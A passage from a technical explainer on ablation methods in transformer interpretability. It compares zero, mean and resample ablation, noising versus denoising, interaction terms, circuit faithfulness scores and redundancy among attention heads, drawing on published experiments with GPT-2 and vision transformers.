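The order probably reflects how much length each replacement value puts back into the residual stream, since a shorter stream causes the scaling up. Zeros put nothing back, and a mean tends to be shorter than a typical output because outputs in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A resampled output has a typical length, so it is more likely to make up for what the ablation removed. The percentages show how often the scaling helped, not how much of the direct effect it restored.

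Zero-ablating another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could even raise the correct token's score when the head had been adding to that score. Normalization alone caused the increase, but an experimenter relying on zero ablation could conclude that a helpful head was harmful. Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it shows the effect well, and they note that zero ablation isn't always so extreme.

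Backup heads may be just as sensitive to the choice of replacement value. According to one account, backup name movers stay inactive because the name movers' output signals that some head has already copied a name. If so, zeroing a name mover removes this signal and activates the backups. Replacing its output with one from another IOI prompt might preserve the signal but with the wrong name, leaving the backups inactive. The second ablation would then look more damaging, even though both remove the same information about the current input.

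### The constant part of a component's output

Zero and mean ablation differ in what they do to the part of an output that is the same for every input. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output as a sum:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average over some reference inputs, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on the current input. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation also removes μ, which later components may rely on.

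Recent experiments on vision transformers found a large effect of this kind. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, and a separate class token gathers information about the whole image. Some models also have registers, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image and take over global computation that would otherwise disturb the patch tokens.

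In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced all four registers throughout the network in two model families, DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3. They tested how well the resulting features supported tasks such as classifying an image or labelling its regions (segmentation), without retraining the models themselves.

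In the smaller DINOv3 model, zeroing the registers cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4% and the segmentation score from 78.5% to 47.6%. Parodi and colleagues also tried three milder replacements: the average register activation at each layer, random noise with the same mean and variance, and register activations from other images. None of these changed either score by more than about one percentage point. In the larger DINOv3 model, zeroing reduced classification accuracy by 36.5 points, while the milder replacements changed it by at most 0.4 points.

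The milder replacements can still reveal dependence, as a test on the class token shows. When Parodi and colleagues replaced this token with its mean, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as under zero ablation and chance level for 1,000 classes. The model therefore depends on the class token's information about the particular image, whereas any typical activation is enough for the registers.

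Parodi and colleagues also checked whether the milder replacements changed anything inside the models. In DINOv3, the patch features hardly changed, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with their intact values. DINOv2 is better evidence, because the similarity there fell to about 0.95 and performance still held. Zeroing lowered the similarity to about 0.6 in both models.

Parodi and colleagues could identify an image's class from individual registers, so the registers carry relevant information. The class token, which stayed in place when they replaced the registers, may carry the same information. The milder replacements show that zeroing exaggerates how much the model depends on the registers' contents, but not whether those contents are redundant or unused. Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to models used without further training.

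In language models, the replacement value affects how much of a network researchers can remove. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) reduced GPT-2 small to the parts it needs for a single task, such as supplying the last letter of an acronym (the "O" in "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer"). The algorithm works backwards from the last layer, ablating each component in turn and making the removal permanent if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold.

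With zero ablation, the algorithm could remove only about 20% of the model, not counting its token embeddings, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, it removed 33% while accuracy on the test prompts stayed at 100%. This smaller model kept every MLP layer but only two of the 144 attention heads, so constants could replace the outputs of the other 142 on this task. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeroing puts later components in unfamiliar states. Self-repair is a less likely explanation for the gap because it would make zeroing look less harmful.

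Fixing a unit at its mean activation can do more damage than fixing it at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, where they ablated units in three image classifiers, the largest a 50-layer network. They therefore used zeros in all their ablation experiments.

A likely reason is that these networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often received zeros in training. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.5. Zeroing the unit changes nothing on 95% of images, whereas mean ablation changes its output on those images from 0 to 0.5, a value no image would produce. This gives later layers weak, false evidence for the unit's feature, which adds up if an experimenter ablates hundreds of such units together. Attention head outputs and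 register activations are rarely zero, so results from ReLU units don't carry over to them.

Mean ablation also needs a suitable set of reference inputs. In the IOI task, every prompt can have the same grammar. But Park and colleagues studied models that write long solutions to mathematics problems, where prompts differ in length and content and a head may be active at any stage of the reasoning. In a preliminary test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they mean-ablated five heads that became active in the problem-solving circuit after additional training, and separately five heads from the original model's circuit. In both cases, the score on a set of competition problems fell from about 60 to about 50.

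Park and colleagues took this as a sign that mean ablation did not distinguish well enough between the groups, and used zero ablation for their main experiments. But the two groups may have mattered about equally, and producing larger contrasts does not make a method more accurate. In one of the main experiments, zeroing a third group of heads, taken from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the same model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks. The model may have needed the information in those heads, or only their constant output. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in the sense that removing them completely harms its performance.

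### Gaussian noise and token swaps

Experimenters can also corrupt the input and let the network compute the replacement values. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of doing this. One adds strong Gaussian noise to the starting vectors of the important tokens. The other replaces those tokens with related ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In both cases, Zhang and Nanda then used denoising to see which components restored the right answer.

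Zhang and Nanda first studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues had corrupted inputs with noise and concluded that MLP layers in the early-middle part of the network were especially important at the last token of the subject. When Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped tokens instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token swaps.

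Part of this difference may come from how much information each method removes. After a swap to "The Colosseum", the subject of the sentence is still a landmark, so restoring a component can only bring back what distinguishes the two landmarks. Noise may also remove the information that the subject is a landmark. A larger effect under noise could therefore be accurate, because it would include the recovery of that information too.

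Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's normal operation. They looked for evidence in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small by corrupting only the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". On normal prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After the change to "Mary", the correct answer became "John", and the name movers behaved the same way with the names reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

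The divided attention alone doesn't prove disruption, because clean deletion should also produce it. A head that no longer receives information about which name occurs twice has little basis for favoring either. Zhang and Nanda's restoration of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention, is more convincing evidence. After a swap, restoring these heads recovered the whole logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the normal run). After noise, it recovered only 0.49, so something other than the missing S-inhibition signal must have been interfering with the name movers.

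Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that normally helps with the task, appear to harm performance. This head is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy vectors directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

The two methods also identified different heads as important. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects by the probability of the right answer, token swaps identified three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers. Noise identified two S-inhibition heads and no name movers, but found a duplicate-token head that the swaps missed. All the heads either method found belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but both lists were incomplete.

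The choice of tokens to corrupt also affected the results. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. Changing the second "John" affects which name is the answer, while changing the first two names affects what the name movers have to copy. An experiment can only detect components that process the information the corruption changed.

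Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where suitable tokens exist and using noise otherwise. They don't claim that results obtained with noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps produced more concentrated effects than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate how localized a behaviour is.

### Scores for whole circuits

Replacement values also affect how researchers judge a proposed circuit. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's performance remains:

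faithfulness = 100% × logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit scored 87% on this measure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable methods and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger margin over the wrong one than the full model does, so the ablated parts must have reduced that margin on balance, or their replacement values must have increased it.

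Resampled values gave lower scores than means, although for one version of the test the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging over more reference prompts raised the score. The score also depended on whether Miller and colleagues ablated whole components or only the connections between them. Ablating a component passes the replacement value to every later component, while ablating one connection passes it only to the component at the end of that connection. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions, but had tested it by ablating whole components. The test that best matches their description gave a median score well above 100%.

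Self-repair outside the circuit can't explain much of this variation, because the experimenter overwrites the outputs of the components there. The main differences are in the information that the replacement values supply and the connections through which it reaches the circuit.

The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose that on two prompts the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages produced much higher scores. On some prompts the percentage reached tens of thousands. Such values can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, but the spread was wide even without the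 extremes. A circuit can therefore have a good average score but reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on many individual prompts.

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained model, so it is hard to say which score is right. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied small transformers compiled from a written program instead of trained. One of these transformers outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". The program shows exactly which connections the model uses. One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input.

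Resample ablation leaves the useful positional information in this connection unchanged, because the replacement input has the same positions. The connection therefore counts as outside the circuit under resample ablation, but as essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information. Both answers are correct, and they differ even though the toy model has no backup and its algorithm is fully known.

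This ambiguity affected an earlier comparison of three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. The algorithms used resample ablation, but the researchers graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and graded all three against the circuit that resample ablation requires, each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly.

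Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a circuit only together with an ablation method. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only select the right name. The recommendation for zero ablation works best in a compiled model, where zeroing removes a known piece of information. In a trained model, zeroing can also push later components into unfamiliar states, so the resulting circuit may include components that don't affect whether the model outputs a name.

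## Why removing a component and restoring it can disagree

An experimenter with a matched pair of prompts has to choose a direction as well as a replacement value. Noising puts the component's corrupted output into the normal run, and denoising puts its normal output into the corrupted run. Two toy networks show that the resulting effect sizes can disagree completely, even though both tests swap the same two outputs.

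### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Suppose components a and b both output 1 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted input. If the network computes y = max(a, b), either component alone can produce an output of 1. Noising a gives max(0, 1) = 1, the same as the intact output, so the measured effect is 0. Denoising a gives max(1, 0) = 1, up from 0 in the corrupted run, so the effect is 1.

If the network computes y = min(a, b), it needs both components, and the results reverse. Noising a lowers the output from 1 to min(0, 1) = 0, an effect of 1. Denoising a leaves the output at min(1, 0) = 0, an effect of 0.

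Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same contrast using OR and AND gates. In their account, noising tests whether a component's normal output is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, while each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient. They associate AND gates with components that depend on one another in series, and OR gates with components that work in parallel, such as backup heads.

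Their example of a serial circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer recognizes the combination and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the circuit needs the head, the neuron and both words' starting vectors. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't help, because the word at the second position is still wrong. Restoring the neuron's output does, because it already reflects what the earlier components did on the normal prompt. So successfully denoising a late component is not evidence that the earlier ones don't matter.

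Often, the contributions of components add up. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an ADDER gate. Suppose y = a + b, where a and b are each 1 when clean and 0 when noised. Noising a lowers the output from 2 to 1, and denoising it when both are noised raises the output from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1 in both directions.

Chen and colleagues use these differences to classify the connections between components in a trained model. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They assign connections that appear only in the noising circuit to AND gates, those that appear only in the denoising circuit to OR gates, and those that appear in both to ADDER gates.

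A search by noising may still find part of an OR gate. ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any whose removal changes little. If it removes a's connection first, b's becomes essential, so ACDC keeps one of the two, and the search order determines which. EAP uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others are intact, so it keeps neither.

To check the classification, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two connections to the same gate in GPT-2 small and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. In AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one had little effect. In ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

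The gates also matched the known roles of heads in the IOI circuit. Connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that supply one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually combined heads with different roles, as when an induction head needed both previous-token and duplicate-token heads.

Chen and colleagues also built a search that uses both directions at once. On IOI and two other tasks, removing the circuit it found harmed the model more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of connections, as expected if the noising circuit left out parts of OR gates. The combined search also gave more consistent results across random seeds when they ran EdgePruning, an algorithm that learns which connections to keep, on IOI. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs of noising circuits differed on average in about 90 more connections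 than pairs of combined circuits.

With ACDC and EdgePruning, however, when everything outside the circuit was ablated, the combined circuit reproduced the model's behaviour only about as well as the noising circuit did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing methods.

The classification also depends on the size of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will contain some ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, which will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections, which kept these errors at an acceptable level in a test on IOI. The proportions of the gates still varied by algorithm: ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while EdgePruning found far more ADDER connections than AND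 or OR connections. The results don't settle how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small.

Two later papers reuse the three gates and the combined search. *CLUE* (2025) locates circuits to make a model forget specific knowledge, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines how well such localization works when a model is trained further.

### The interaction term

Components in trained networks are rarely perfect gates, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the disagreement between noising and denoising as a quantity that can take any value. They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how a cause produces its effect through intermediate steps. "Indirect" refers to the route from the input through the component to the output. Both effects include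 later components' responses, so an NIE is a total effect in the sense of the earlier sections.

Let m be the component's output on the normal input and q everything else in the residual stream at that point, with m′ and q′ for the corrupted input. Y(q, m) is the measured output of the network. Then:

NIE = Y(q, m) − Y(q, m′)

PIE = Y(q′, m) − Y(q′, m′)

INT = Y(q, m) − Y(q, m′) − Y(q′, m) + Y(q′, m′)

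INT is the interaction, and subtracting the PIE from the NIE shows that NIE = PIE + INT. For component a in the three toy networks, the values are:

| Network | Y(q, m) | Y(q, m′) | Y(q′, m) | Y(q′, m′) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER: a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

INT has the opposite sign to the interaction in the earlier example of two identical circuits. That calculation measured losses from the intact network, so redundancy gave +1. INT measures gains from the corrupted run, so redundancy gives −1, because restoring both components gains less than the two separate gains combined.

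In the AND gate, the interaction between a and b accounts for the whole difference between the normal and corrupted runs. Restoring either one alone leaves the output unchanged, and restoring both raises it by 1. The measurements don't determine how to divide that 1 between a and b.

### Why the interaction rarely disappears

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT is an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. A transformer always has such a bypass because its components only add to the residual stream. The stream's existing content and the outputs of other heads in the same layer continue alongside whatever a component writes. Replacing one component's output leaves all of this in place, so the later layers receive a corrupted m with a normal q in a noising run, and a normal m with a corrupted q in a denoising run.

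Whether this matters depends on the later layers. They receive only the sum q + m, so we can write Y(q, m) = Ψ(q + m), where Ψ is everything the network does after that point. If Ψ is additive, for example Ψ(z) = c + w · z, the terms in the formula for INT cancel to zero, and the component contributes the same amount whatever else is in the stream.

If Ψ is curved, the terms don't cancel. Chen and colleagues show this with toy gates whose output depends on z = a + b, the number of active components. Their OR gate outputs 0, 1 and 1 for z = 0, 1 and 2. The curve flattens, so the second active component adds nothing and INT is negative. Their AND gate outputs 0, 0 and 1. This curve bends upward because only the second active component raises the output, so INT is positive.

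For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that INT equals the average curvature of Ψ along the changes in m and q, multiplied by the sizes of both changes. For example, if Ψ(z) = z² and both changes equal 1, the curvature is 2, so the product is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Computing INT directly gives the same result, 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Attention, normalization and the usual activation functions are all curved, so there is no reason to expect INT to be exactly zero in a trained transformer.

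The result also suggests that noising and denoising should agree more on similar prompts, because m and q then change less. Heimersheim and Nanda find that noising tends to flag many components and denoising few, and that using a narrow set of prompts reduces both tendencies.

### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by noising and by denoising on several tasks and models, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, so the two methods gave almost the same ranking. In GPT-2 medium, however, the correlation on IOI was only 0.15. In GPT-2 XL it was 0.10 on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

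*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in attention and MLP layers, tested on 71 pairs of prompts. Layer 24 had the largest effect of any attention layer under both noising and denoising, but noising it disrupted the behaviour much more than denoising it restored the behaviour. The paper concludes that the layer is more necessary than sufficient. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' terms, this is a positive interaction, as in an AND gate. The layer probably relies on other components that denoising left corrupted.

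Researchers often test interpretability methods on small transformers compiled from written programs. In 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, the interaction was close to zero. Noising and denoising give nearly the same ranking in those models, so a method that can't handle interactions may still get a perfect score. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a trained model with backups or long chains of dependent components.

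### Why neither ranking is the right one

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the disagreement most closely in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. The effects below are changes in the logit difference, and the ranks order the model's 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

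| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
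| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 looks almost nine times as important under denoising as under noising. Denoising restores the head's output in the corrupted run, where it adds "Mary" to a stream that contains no other evidence for that name. Noising removes the output from the normal run, but the loss is small because other heads still supply the name and later heads can compensate.

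The result for head 9.6 is more misleading. Noising it raised the logit difference, so a researcher who relied on noising would rank this name mover among the three most harmful heads in the model. Noising also understates the importance of the backups. The four that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. The S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads only steer the name movers. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary" at all, so restoring one of these heads leaves the name movers with nothing correct to copy. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues use 26 as the cutoff because the published circuit has 26 heads.)

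A researcher could make the two rankings agree by choosing other prompts, but neither ranking would necessarily be more complete. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the prompts by swapping individual tokens, INT nearly vanished and the rankings almost matched. But noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. A likely reason is that a swap can leave a repeated name in the prompt, so the heads that detect repetition produce similar outputs on both inputs.

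These figures are averages, and the values vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than the average.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed similar problems with causes that can stand in for each other. On the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalized, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that ablation studies assume this theory and inherit its problems.

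In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused the break. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defines this as overdetermination, where an event has several independently sufficient causes. The OR gate has this structure. In Mueller's version, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, so removing either one changes little.

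In preemption, one cause produces an effect and thereby prevents a backup cause from producing it. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

A small change to the toy network shows why the distinction matters. Let a be 1 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one, as before, and let the output be y = a + b. The backup is now b = s × (1 − a), where s is 1 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one. The backup therefore needs information from the normal input and is 0 whenever a is 1.

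Noising a has an effect of 0 because b takes over, while denoising a has an effect of 1. INT is therefore −1, as in the OR gate. But b outputs 0 in both the normal and the corrupted run, so swapping its outputs changes nothing. Its NIE, PIE and INT are all zero, the same as for a component that has nothing to do with the task. Heimersheim and Nanda's suggestion to think of backups as OR gates therefore fits a but not b.

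Mueller notes that an experimenter can find such a backup by first ablating the component it stands in for, and says that single ablations would reveal the component itself. In the toy network, noising does not reveal the component because b compensates completely. Compensation in trained models is usually partial.

Some theories of causation handle preemption by asking whether the effect would depend on the cause if the backup process were ignored (*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, 2025). Joseph Halpern's modified definition of causation, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, lets a tester hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause.

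Freezing later components in a network applies the same idea. If an experimenter freezes b at 0, its value in the normal run, noising a lowers y from 1 to 0, which reveals a's contribution. In the OR gate, b is 1 in the normal run, so noising a still has no effect when b is frozen. Freezing therefore reveals the contribution of a component whose backup is inactive in the normal run, but not of one whose duplicate is already active.

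Mueller recommends both ablating active components and inserting high activations into inactive ones. Inserting b = 1 into the corrupted run of the toy network gives y = 1, so this test would reveal the silent backup that denoising missed. It would also flag any other component that can produce the answer when its activation is set high, even if the network never uses that component for the task.

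When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found preemption in language models but no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination. He observed that the effects of parallel components usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect of its own. Chen and colleagues later found OR gates in GPT-2 small, which is evidence that near-duplicates exist there. But ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than OR gates did, which supports Mueller's observation.

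Mueller objects that single-component tests may miss components systematically. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these tests will repeatedly miss the same kinds. This could matter even if overdetermination is uncommon and a researcher would accept missing a few components in exchange for a faster search.

### Using the interaction as a measurement

INT complicates both rankings, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report it rather than try to eliminate it. Denoising removes INT from the measurement but misses heads that matter only alongside others. Switching to prompts with little interaction can hide the same heads. Combining several components into one unit leaves the interaction between that unit and the rest of the network.

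Calculating INT also adds little work for anyone who tests in both directions, because it uses only the normal run, the corrupted run and the two patched runs. But it does require a corrupted prompt. A mean activation generally isn't the component's output on any input, so mean ablation has no corrupted run in which to restore the normal output.

Together, PIE and INT separate several groups of heads in the IOI circuit. Name movers and most backups have a positive PIE and a negative INT, so they could contribute more than they do in the intact model. The heads that detect the repeated name have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, so their contribution depends on other components. The negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT, so they work against the right answer but do less harm in the intact model than their PIE suggests.

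INT alone doesn't identify a head's function. It is positive both for induction heads, which help the model, and for head 10.7, which lowers the score of the right answer. A negative INT also doesn't show which components a head overlaps with. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have a negative INT, but their effect is about the same whether or not the name movers are working. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.074 but matters much more once the name movers are gone. Only a test that ablates several heads together can show this dependence.

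Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the values in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads' roles through such group ablations. The heads in this circuit also fall into unusually distinct groups. In a model where several components share each function, a single component's INT may combine several relationships, and its sign would be much harder to interpret.

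## Ablating components together to expose redundancy

To expose redundancy, an experimenter has to ablate the suspected components in the same run. Let D(a) be the damage from ablating component a, for example the drop in the logit difference, and D(a, b) the damage from ablating a and b together. Their pairwise interaction is:

I(a, b) = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b)

This is also how much the effect of ablating a grows once b is ablated. Redundancy makes this amount positive, as in the earlier example of two identical circuits, but makes INT negative.

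Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such interactions in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

For three components, the interaction is whatever the separate damages and the pairwise interactions leave unexplained:

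I(a, b, c) = D(a, b, c) − [D(a) + D(b) + D(c)] − [I(a, b) + I(a, c) + I(b, c)]

If any one of three components suffices for a behaviour, ablating one or two of them does no damage, and only ablating all three shows that they matter. The same applies to larger sets, so a full account needs a run for every subset. A group of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, but it misses redundancy among three or more heads.

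### What the sign of an interaction means

A negative interaction usually means one component depends on the other. S-inhibition head 8.6 passes on information that induction head 5.5 helps to supply. Ablating them separately causes drops of 1.21 and 1.08, and ablating both causes a drop about 0.5 smaller than the sum, because without 5.5, head 8.6 has less to pass on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repeated name, and every interaction was negative.

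A positive interaction can occur without redundancy. Head 8.6 also has an interaction of +0.63 with the negative name mover 10.7, although the two heads have opposite effects. Ablating 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but after 8.6 is ablated it raises it by only 0.62, because 10.7 is then lowering the logit difference by less. Experimenters therefore have to check the heads' separate effects as well as their interaction.

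The joint test also has to include the right components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares summed and joint damage for the name movers and their backups, on prompts where the intact logit difference is 2.57:

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone doesn't reveal the redundancy. Ablating all eleven heads together does, because the damage is about twice the sum of the separate effects. For a random group of eleven heads, the damage roughly equals the sum of the separate effects.

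### Why averaging can blur a backup

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, reduce all these subsets to one number per component. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies them to attention heads by giving each head a gate that can be open or closed. A head's Shapley value is the average gain in performance from opening its gate, taken over all orders in which the heads could be switched on. The average includes cases where the head's backups are on and cases where they are off, so a redundant head no longer scores zero.

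Suppose that removing two components together lowers performance by 1. If they are duplicates, each raises performance by 1 when added first and by 0 when added second, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is ½. The Shapley values are also ½ if each component independently contributes ½, or if one is a main component and the other is a dormant backup that can replace it completely. Shapley values therefore identify components that matter in some circumstances, but don't show which circumstances.

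The value also shrinks as the group grows. If any one of four heads (three name movers and a backup) is enough, the backup adds something only when it is switched on first, which happens in a quarter of all orders. Its value is therefore ¼, the same as that of a component that contributes ¼ in every order.

Exact Shapley values need every subset, so researchers approximate them. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a version that stops at pairs:

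value of i ≈ separate effect of i + ½ × sum of i's pairwise interactions

That paper applies the formula to the entropies of attention patterns, but it also works for ablation damage. The formula fails in the four-component example, where all separate effects and pairwise interactions are zero, so each component would get a value of 0 instead of ¼.

### Redundant heads in a sorting network

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to sort lists of three to seven integers. Each transformer had four layers with four attention heads per layer. Ye then tested them on longer lists and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right.

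Ye compared the damage from ablating each component with the size of the loss gradient for its weights, which researchers often use to decide what to prune. The two measures ranked components differently, with an average correlation of only 0.27 under mean ablation and 0.34 under zero ablation. Some components, mostly heads in the second layer, had large gradients but seemed to do almost nothing.

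Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating all of them in a network together lowered it by 43.8 points, from a starting accuracy of 64% to 78%. Mean and zero ablation had given similar results for single components, so trying a second replacement value would not have exposed the redundancy. Ye does not report which replacement value the joint test used.

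Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this ratio is relative to the average drop for a single head, not the sum of the drops. The ten sorting networks had 35 such heads, an average of 3.5 each. If the joint test removed all of them and nothing else, the separate drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint damage would be roughly four times that. This is still strong evidence of redundancy, but Ye doesn't report the same comparison for other groups of heads, so some of the damage may come from replacing several early outputs at once.

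The results also varied widely between networks. In one, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, single ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and the joint ablation lowered it by only 14. Ye leaves open whether large pretrained models show the same pattern.

Ye uses single ablation as the standard and concludes that gradients overrate these heads. The joint result suggests that single ablation underrated them. When Ye removed the two most overrated components from each sorting network, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points for the two most underrated ones. The gradient ranking therefore matched the effect of removing the components together better than the effect of removing them one at a time.

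### Conditional co-ablation

An experimenter who already knows some of the components behind a behaviour doesn't need to search all subsets. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a method that looks for the backups of a known set:

1. Ablate every other component on its own and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the whole known set and record the new output.
3. Keep the known set ablated, ablate every other component in turn, and measure the further change.
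4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the components by this growth.

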